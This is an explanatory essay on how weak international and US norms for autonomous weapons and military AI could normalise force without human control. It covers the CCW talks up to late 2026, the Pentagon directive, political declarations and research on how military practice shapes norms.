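# How Weak Norms for Military AI Could Make Force Without Human Control Normal, and Who Would Answer for It

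## What it means for a weapon to act without human control

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The landmine is an old and simple example, since the soldier who lays it does not know who or what will set it off. Other systems use radar, cameras and software to search an area, compare each object they detect with a stored description of a target, and fire when the two match. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, programs that propose or rank targets but leave the formal decision to people.

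Both kinds of technology raise the issue of human control, meaning people's ability to understand, direct and stop a particular use of force. Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful" human control, while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". States have argued over such phrases in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. They meet there under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Critics fear that while the rules stay vague, attacks without human control will become normal and nobody will answer for the harm they cause.

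### The targeting cycle

Militaries break an attack into steps. The versions differ, but a simple one is find, identify, decide, attack, and assess. A truck on a road behind the front line can serve as an example.

Finding the truck means watching an area and noticing that something is there. Analysts once did this by watching video, but software now does much of it by scanning radar, heat, sound or image data.

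To identify an object, a machine compares sensor readings with a target profile, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of vehicle. A profile works fairly well for a tank but much worse for a truck, because a truck has the same outline whether it carries soldiers or a fleeing family.

Deciding to attack involves two tasks: ranking the possible targets, which software can do, and judging whether an attack on a particular target would be lawful and worth making. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, holds that a human always makes the decision to attack, even with an autonomous weapon. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) places that decision at the moment of activation. Autonomy therefore makes the human decision earlier and more general. An officer who would have approved a strike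 on a particular truck instead approves strikes on anything that resembles it, within a certain area, for the next few hours.

During the attack, a machine can time the shot and steer the munition, as guided missiles have done for decades. The last step is to assess whether the strike hit its intended target, whether it hurt civilians, and whether the operation should continue. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but it will miss anything the images don't show.

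Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on more than how many steps are automated. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator chooses which target to engage, even if the machine finds, tracks and identifies targets, points them out to the operator, prioritizes them, times the shot and homes in.

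### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses looser terms. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only targets that this person has chosen or approved. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A person is "out of the loop" when nobody can step in after activation. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons, so a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous in American usage.

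These labels describe a person's position but not what that person knows or has time to do. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* demands more. The user must understand both the weapon and the surroundings, and the system may have to run at human speed. On that view, human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. American policy is less strict and does not require constant control by an operator. Just Security recounts that the United States explained in 2016 that it had deliberately kept the word "appropriate" vague because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

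### Three disputed cases

A warship's last defence against missiles is often a close-in weapon system, a fast automatic gun. Sensors track an incoming object, a computer checks whether it matches the profile of a threat, and the gun fires while a sailor supervises. The ICRC and the U.S. Department of Defense both count this as an autonomous weapon, although the Department exempts supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

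In the CCW talks, whether such a gun counted as an autonomous weapon came to depend on the word "identify". Some delegations wanted to define autonomous weapons as those that "identify, select and engage" targets, while others wanted only "select and engage". Laura Varella of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025) that some delegates took "identify" to mean recognising an object that matches a profile, and others took it to mean developing the profile. The ship's gun recognises objects that match a profile but doesn't develop the profile, which engineers write in advance. The second reading would therefore have put the gun, and many other existing weapons, outside any future rules. The states reached a compromise in the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems. They restored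 "identify" but added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

The word "lethal" caused a similar dispute, because a gun that shoots at missiles might not kill anyone. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on the word. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and others replied that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The draft keeps "lethal" but also covers weapons that only damage objects. Neither compromise resolves the practical doubt about the sailor, who may have only seconds to notice an error and stop the gun.

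The second case is a drone that loses its radio link, which is likely under enemy jamming. Suppose a pilot marks a tank on a screen, the signal drops, and the drone follows that tank and hits it. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous because it locks on to a target that a person has already defined, and the Pentagon would call this drone semi-autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way.

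The answer is less certain once the drone has some choice. A U.S. Department of Defense directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

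Real operations have come close to using force without human control. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course without a signal, identify and prioritise targets through onboard vision, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Sometimes the degree of human control depends only on the operator's orders. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target.

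The third case is a target-ranking program, which does not fire anything itself. It might combine drone video, intercepted calls and location data, and give officers a list of people or buildings in order of priority. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such programs, and the CCW draft covers only weapons that work without an operator's intervention. Formally, a human approves every strike. But officers short of time may approve whatever the program proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and then the software has in effect selected the target. A rushed officer with a ranked list might exercise less control than an attentive sailor beside an automatic gun, although only the gun counts as an autonomous weapon. The boundary will probably get harder to draw. Scale AI, an American company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out sequences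 of actions, and Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's scheme.

### Three duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and states agree that it applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its duties matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. They must also spare fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves, and when in doubt they must presume that a person is a civilian.

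Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula exists for weighing one against the other.

Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

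All three duties call for judgment about a particular situation, and the user of an autonomous weapon must make that judgment before the situation arises. The ICRC concludes that, when activating the weapon, a commander must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period of its operation. This is feasible for warships and radars, whose military status does not change from hour to hour. It is much harder for a civilian truck that soldiers borrow for a day. The ICRC considers it hardest for people, because a sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it.

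Russia draws a different conclusion from the same law. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons bring large advantages under humanitarian law and that each state should choose its own forms of control. The disagreement matters little in practice for a missile over open sea, but in a town it could determine who lives. There the ICRC has the stronger argument unless someone shows that sensors can reliably detect surrender or civilian use.

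### Law, promises and habits

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate conduct, whether or not it is law. The strongest norms are legal rules. States write some of these rules into treaties. Others are part of customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. A state that breaks a legal rule incurs state responsibility, the duty to answer for the breach and repair it.

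Political commitments lack that force. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on the final version of the expert group's text in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye had stated beforehand that the text creates no new legal obligations. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS wrote "prohibited" largely where existing law already forbids something, and "should" for most of the measures that would secure human control in practice, such as limits on a weapon's area and duration of operation or a means of switching it off. The Pentagon's directive, a national policy, does bind American forces, but the government can rewrite it, and the White House ordered a review in 2026.

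De facto standards are practices that count as normal because armed forces commonly follow them without objection, even though no one agreed to them. The current standard for autonomous weapons is fairly strict. The ICRC observes that militaries typically use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. Landmines are the main exception. The ICRC holds that existing law already requires much of this restraint, but not all states agree, and no treaty on autonomous weapons spells out the limits. Armed forces could therefore relax these limits without any change to the written law.

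### From unclear rules to unanswered harm

The fear about weak norms involves a chain of five steps. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

1. The rules stay unclear. This is an observation. Al-Monitor (2026) described specific binding standards for these weapons as virtually non-existent, and in November 2026 the CCW's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The United States and Russia deny that new rules are needed, because they consider existing law sufficient.

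2. Armed forces adopt whatever is convenient in war. Observers can see part of this already. AI-assisted weapons have appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and the ICRC reports growing interest in swarms, in offensive weapons and in a broader range of targets. Since most autonomous weapons still operate under supervision, the direction is clearer than the distance travelled.

3. Repeated practice becomes the accepted standard. This is mainly a prediction. The ICRC warned in March 2024 that without new rules, practices might arise that erode existing protections. The history of landmines shows that practice does not always harden into acceptance: armies used them widely, and the harm led many states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. That ban came only after the harm, however.

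4. The new standard brings unintended harm and makes intentions harder to read. The technical causes of error are well known, among them hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions between systems, but how often they will kill civilians is a forecast. Ambiguity has already occurred. After a UN report in 2021 on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked autonomously, and the manufacturer disputed it.

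5. No one is answerable. Lawyers speak of an accountability gap when unlawful or wrongful harm occurs and nobody can in practice make any person or state answer for it. A crime requires a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a commander who trusted the weapon may have had none of these. Command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, fits badly when the immediate cause is a machine. States in the GGE on LAWS affirmed that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which leaves open whether anyone could prove a case against a person. This last step is a prediction too, and it rests more on legal reasoning than on a record of trials.

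## The rules for military AI at the end of 2026 and what they leave open

The feared chain of events begins with unclear rules. By December 2026 governments had produced many texts on military AI, though critics sometimes speak as if no rules existed. These texts were of several kinds: guiding principles, an agreed list of elements for a possible treaty, UN resolutions, a political declaration, an American directive and a draft American statute. Nearly all of them mention human control or human judgment, but most are not binding, and the binding ones do not define their key terms.

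### The CCW's principles and draft text

The CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and states must check that a new weapon is legal while developing it. The principle closest to human control concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. Under that wording, an engineer's choices at the factory might count as much as an officer's during an attack. The principles are a political commitment without legal force and set no minimum level of human involvement.

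The CCW's expert group then tried to write a more exact text. Its draft followed a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the design and use of the rest. In a joint paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), supportive states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate.

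Meanwhile, the GGE on LAWS had dropped the ban that mattered most for human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 version banned only weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use lawfully, weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. It described human judgment and control as "needed" to ensure compliance with the law.

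The change affects what counts as a breach. If states ban weapons that lack human control, a state breaks the rule by using one, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If control is only a means of complying with other rules, a critic probably has to show that the state broke one of those. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) made a similar complaint in January. It acknowledged that the draft contained obligations on human control, but said the draft did not make a weapon illegal for lacking it. It also objected that the group had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users.

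The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Beforehand, the ICRC (2026) listed the parts of the July draft it considered essential, including the definition of the weapons and the paragraphs on human control and predictability. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt that draft or a stronger one, arguing that anything less would undo years of progress. The states adopted a weaker text than the July draft. Austria's delegate complained at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had forced through deletions and other changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations transcript.

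Delegates identified several gaps in the final text. France listed legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical side of testing, and the practical implementation of accountability. The December draft had covered the first two. Without them, software that keeps learning in the field could come to differ from the version that lawyers approved. Panama wanted practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. Italy welcomed the recognition of both but said people exercise them "directly or indirectly", which again leaves room for control at a great distance.

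The text still has some value. All 128 parties now share a definition of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said they had long been unable to agree on, and agree that control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law. But the text doesn't bind any state or specify how much control is enough.

### How consensus produced the November result

Many governments wanted to go further. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In the committee's previous round, a general resolution on military AI had passed by a similar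 margin, 166 votes to 5, although one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons drew 44 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Such resolutions are recommendations and do not oblige any state to negotiate or give up a weapon.

Those 163 votes counted for little at the CCW because its members decide such questions by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The convention last adopted a new protocol in 2003. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that the previous review conference, in 2021, also ended without binding controls.

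The review conference of November 2026 began with an ambitious proposal. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol, which is a treaty attached to the convention. A group of seven countries wanted to finish within a year. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks from Geneva and openly favours a treaty, described the week in detail. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the retreat went roughly as follows:

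- On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. Even so, Schialer's proposal gained the support of a clear majority in the first part of the week.
- By Thursday evening every operative part stood in square brackets, the diplomats' sign for disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" was on offer in place of "negotiate", and "instrument" in place of "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon delegates looked at a "framework protocol", a term few of them understood. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument presumed to become a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
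- At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The pattern follows from the rule because a government content with no agreement can wait, while those that want one must keep offering concessions until it stops objecting. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, which made waiting even easier.

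Accounts differ on who was to blame for the block. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributed it to Russia alone, while Jurist cited opposition from both Russia and the United States. Løvold's chronology suggests that both governments weakened the text during the week and that Russia made the final objections.

Under the resulting two-year mandate, the expert group will draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will decide on its legal form only after the drafting, again by consensus, so a government that dislikes the result will have another chance to block it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". It is an advance, though a modest one. The group's earlier mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and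 it now has to produce the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Supporters of a treaty could pursue it in other ways. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. States could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that moving the talks could split the effort, and Britain, India and South Korea also prefer to stay in the CCW.

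It is a little uncertain how many states support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98 halfway through the conference, but Jurist described the same count as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty.

### Political declarations and summits

Some governments have tried promises instead of treaties. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of new systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems for defined purposes, train personnel against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in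 unintended ways. The declaration has no legal force, and no body checks compliance. Each state decides for itself which uses are consequential and how much testing is enough.

A parallel series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Spain in February 2026, each producing a non-binding text. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the powers that refused to sign the 2026 text. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* argues that the Chinese and American refusals made other countries more hesitant. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". Every country might be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears that it will restrain its own forces and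 a less scrupulous enemy will not.

The American refusal is hard to reconcile with the US delegation's argument in Geneva nine months later for voluntary norms instead of a treaty. The United States may have objected only to this particular text, but refusing a voluntary commitment still weakens its case that such commitments can replace law.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that international efforts on military AI broadened and deepened during 2025, and that talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York. In 2026 UN members also discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders, but those discussions have not yet produced rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time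 for informed human judgment.

### What American policy requires

The most detailed public policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that anyone who commands or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use. The glossary defines more than a dozen terms, including "failure" and "operator", but not this phrase. Just Security explains that the appropriate level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and how the weapon might fail. An officer can weigh these factors, but they do not set a threshold.

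Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before any unit can use them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

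Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised defences such as a warship's automatic gun. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", another undefined phrase. The general requirement of human judgment still applies after a waiver, but senior officials no longer test whether the weapon meets it. Because wars produce urgent needs, the review is easiest to waive when there is the most pressure to use the weapon.

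The directive binds the Pentagon and its forces, but not foreign armies or American intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon. It excludes mines, cyber tools and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It also seems not to cover programs that only rank targets.

A Pentagon official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive is less strict than that, since it lets senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that American forces have used an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct denial. Outsiders have little evidence because the Pentagon rarely discusses how it has applied the review.

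The directive may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week later. He argued that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might trick poorly tested systems into causing them. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update at the Pentagon, was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

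The revision was still pending in late July, and the deadline passed in early September. Public reporting since then does not establish whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. Organisational changes are moving faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that set a target of October 2027 for the initial operation of a new command, which will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes.

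Congress could make some of the policy harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to permit human supervision and intervention, switch to manual control when something fails, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses and could not use AI to decide on a nuclear launch. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The office that would have to check how the weapons perform in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

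In that form the rules were a committee's proposal and bound nobody. They also repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association sees the draft as an attempt to spell out that principle, while NOTUS observes that the text does not detail what the judgment would look like. Both are right, because the draft specifies what a weapon must let its operator do, such as stop an attack, but not what the operator must know or consider before allowing one. Even so, a record of how the weapon chose its target would give investigators evidence that the present rules do not guarantee.

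### Limits set by an AI supplier

Private companies can also limit what armies do with their products. In February 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to exclude that use, while the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use the model within the law.

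A supplier's terms can be more specific than any of the diplomatic texts, and a company can enforce them by refusing to sell. But the terms bind only the customer who accepts them, so they don't affect any other country's army. A government that dislikes one company's conditions can also buy from another or build its own model. A democratic objection is that voters did not choose the company's managers to decide how the country fights. The reply is that a company need not sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

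Such terms also depend on disputed definitions. Orders alone can determine whether a drone such as the Altius acts autonomously, so a supplier might provide software for a permitted use and never learn that new orders had made that use forbidden. A limit on autonomous weapons also does not cover decision support. NOTUS mentions reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. If people formally approved the strikes, that work falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

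### The case for new law and the case against

States agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but not on whether it is enough.

Those who want a treaty argue that states wrote the existing rules for people who judge a situation as they find it. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. General duties don't specify how much uncertainty is too much. Austria adds that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation, which could undermine the law as a whole. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told ThePrint that some states also want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals,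 not on machines.

Russia's delegate, who wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, called such control important but saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia's emphasis on human control has varied. CIGI quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that his country's priorities were "somewhat different". If every state defines control for itself, no state can be shown to have failed to exercise it, except perhaps by its own admission.

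The United States makes a more moderate case. It wants experts to clarify how existing law applies, and states to exchange information about their practice. It stresses that the technology changes quickly, and a detailed treaty could indeed ban older designs but fail to cover new ones. India similarly argues that rules should not stigmatise new technology or ignore the different security situations of states.

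Yet the American delegate also said that the expert group had not had enough time to agree on how existing rules apply to these weapons, or on when a modified weapon needs a new review. This weakens the claim that current law already gives sufficient guidance. Agreed guidelines might supply the missing detail, so a treaty may not be necessary, but guidelines would not bind a reluctant government.

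Supporters of a treaty also face a problem, because "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is hardly more precise than the Pentagon's phrase. A treaty built on it would make a vague duty binding without clarifying it. Legal force would help most if the treaty also set definite limits, such as a ban on weapons that target people or a requirement that a user can always call off an attack.

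### Testing the rules on a single order

A hypothetical case shows how much the existing texts settle. An officer sends drones over a town to attack any military truck they find. The drones switch themselves off after six hours, but nobody can recall them before then.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Does the order break them? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | All parties to the conflict | Yes, if the officer could not expect every strike to be lawful. Lawyers might disagree about that. |
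| 2019 guiding principles | Nobody, legally | Probably not. The officer remains responsible. |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Nobody | Perhaps not. The area and time have limits, and the drones deactivate themselves. |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Endorsing states, politically only | Probably. Nobody can switch off a drone that misbehaves. |
| U.S. Department of Defense directive | American forces | Yes, if the drones needed senior approval and had neither that nor a waiver. The lack of a recall probably breaks it too, but six hours is acceptable if the commander intended six hours. |
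| Senate committee draft | Nobody yet | Yes. It would require a way to intervene or stop the attack. |

Some of the existing rules are specific enough that a violation would be clear. They cover equipment and procedure, such as whether an operator can stop the weapon or whether the right official has signed off. Violations of rules about the quality of human judgment are much harder to identify, because no text specifies how long a weapon may search for targets, how many it may strike, or how well the officer must understand what it will do.

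A vague rule can still be useful. Proportionality has no formula either, yet armed forces teach it and lawyers argue cases about it. General standards acquire meaning when someone applies them to particular events and publishes the reasons. This has barely begun for autonomous weapons. The CCW texts provide for no court or inspectors, and the Pentagon reviews its own weapons largely out of public view. Until others define the standard, its meaning will depend on what armies choose to do.

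General humanitarian law covers any attack based on the advice of target-ranking software, and the 2023 declaration calls for testing and training. But the CCW's definition excludes such software, the Pentagon's directive does not govern it as a weapon, and no binding international rule specifies how carefully an officer must check a target the software proposes.

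## How repeated practice turns into an accepted standard

Diplomats have not agreed how much human control is enough, but engineers, instructors and officers must already decide how many seconds an operator gets to veto a shot, what the screen displays, and whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. Bode and Huelss (2018) argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that decisions like these, repeated often enough, create norms of their own. If they are right, armed forces could settle what human control means without any government proposing a standard.

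### How a working method becomes a norm

Most research on international norms describes a public process in which campaigners or governments propose a standard, persuade others, and eventually win enough support for a treaty or at least a taboo. The political scientists Bode and Huelss object that this account starts too late. Armies had used chemical and nuclear weapons, and had formed ideas about their proper use, before governments regulated and stigmatised them. Scholars have studied the later debates closely but paid less attention to where those first ideas came from.

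Bode and Huelss look for the origin of norms in practices, which they define as "patterned actions in social context". For autonomous weapons, these include development, testing, training and use.

Repeated practice can make weaker human control standard without anyone deciding that it is acceptable. Suppose a company builds a drone that picks out targets and gives its operator ten seconds to object, because targets tend to escape during a longer wait. Instructors teach crews to intervene only if something looks wrong. Crews that follow this drill destroy more targets in the field, so commanders write it into standing procedure. An operator who wants a full minute for each target now looks slow instead of careful. Other armies notice the results and buy or copy the system. When diplomats eventually discuss how long an operator should have, ten seconds is the normal figure, and a government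 that wants more has to explain why the existing practice is wrong.

The design stage matters most in this sequence because choices made then carry over into later stages. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode explains that developers need to decide during design and testing how people can understand and question a system's output. Once armed forces are using the system, there are limits to what anyone can change.

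In 2018 Bode and Huelss had little direct evidence about autonomous weapons, so they relied largely on the American drone programme. The United States used remotely piloted drones to kill suspected terrorists abroad, and supporters argued that the strikes were precise and kept American troops safe. In a 2013 poll, 75 percent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets that officials considered a threat. Bode and Huelss conclude that military usefulness had become a source of public legitimacy, and that other states could exploit the precedent.

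The drone programme shows that a new way of using force can become routine while its legality remains in dispute. It is an imperfect analogy for machines selecting targets, because people chose the targets of those strikes and the legal dispute was about whom a state may kill and where. A poll of Americans is also not evidence of acceptance elsewhere.

### What is right and what works

The theory depends on distinguishing fundamental norms from procedural ones. Fundamental norms, such as human rights, public accountability and limits on the use of force, express what people consider morally right or what the law requires. Procedural norms express what an organisation considers suitable for its task. In an army, these include efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy.

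Bode and Huelss think standard procedures can determine what fundamental norms mean, as well as put them into practice. The usual view is hierarchical, with procedures merely implementing norms. The political scientist Antje Wiener, whose classification Bode and Huelss adapt, treats standard procedures as more specific than fundamental norms and less open to ethical dispute.

The duty of constant care for civilians, for example, is a fundamental norm, but it contains no checklist, so an army has to write one. The list might tell crews to compare two images and consult a map of protected sites. If crews have less time, the army may drop the map check. After some years, officers who have followed the shorter list will sincerely believe that they have taken constant care. Outsiders seldom argue about checklists because they look technical, and this lack of scrutiny may make procedural norms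 more powerful.

Usefulness can also become a moral argument. Protecting one's own soldiers is efficient, and the public considers it right. Bode and Huelss expect that if armies could show that autonomous weapons reduce civilian casualties, both the military and lawyers would see the weapons as appropriate, although the public might still reject machines that make life-and-death decisions.

Not all procedural norms favour autonomy. Military organisations are built around control, and officers may not want to give it up. The United States cancelled several programmes for autonomous weapons after considerable investment, and one analyst saw a "cultural disinclination" in the American forces to leave attack decisions to software. Bode and Huelss still expected the perceived advantages of autonomy to prevail, and the first army that exploited them to put pressure on the rest. This forecast does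 not follow from the theory, which explains how practice can set a standard but not which one.

### Evidence from 28 air defence systems

Air defence is a better test than remotely piloted drones, because armed forces have been automating parts of it for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, such as the automatic guns that protect warships. Another eleven defend a wider area with missiles, and six intercept ballistic missiles.

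Bode and Watts chose 28 systems, not at random, but to cover all three types, the main producing countries, and the period from the 1970s to the present. They deliberately included the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which others had considered unproblematic, as well as systems that had shot down airliners. Twelve of the 28 are American or Russian.

The researchers recorded each system's history, upgrades and automated functions. They also used two rough indicators of the pressure on human operators, which were the time the system can take in automatic mode between detecting a target and engaging it, and the number of targets it can track or engage at once. The information came from manufacturers' advertising, defence ministries, think tanks, news reports and existing databases. They added detailed studies of accidents, including the Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft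 in 2003.

Several close-in weapons reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's S-400, which covers a much larger area, reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. The operator is in the loop in manual mode but only on the loop in automatic mode.

Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had moved operators from active control to passive supervision. The operators had less to do, but the remaining work was harder because they had to detect a complex machine's rare mistakes within seconds. Each upgrade was a modest response to faster missiles, and none amounted to a decision to reduce the role of people. This fits the theory's account of gradual change.

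Bode and Watts acknowledge that their catalogue has limits and call its entries indicative, not definite. Armies keep many technical details secret, manufacturers may exaggerate, and companies and governments use the word "autonomous" differently. Most importantly, rules of engagement are rarely public, and a system that can fire automatically may seldom do so. A response time of six seconds also measures the machine's speed, not what the operator knows. An officer who has watched the sky for an hour before switching to automatic mode is in a better position than one who has just sat down.

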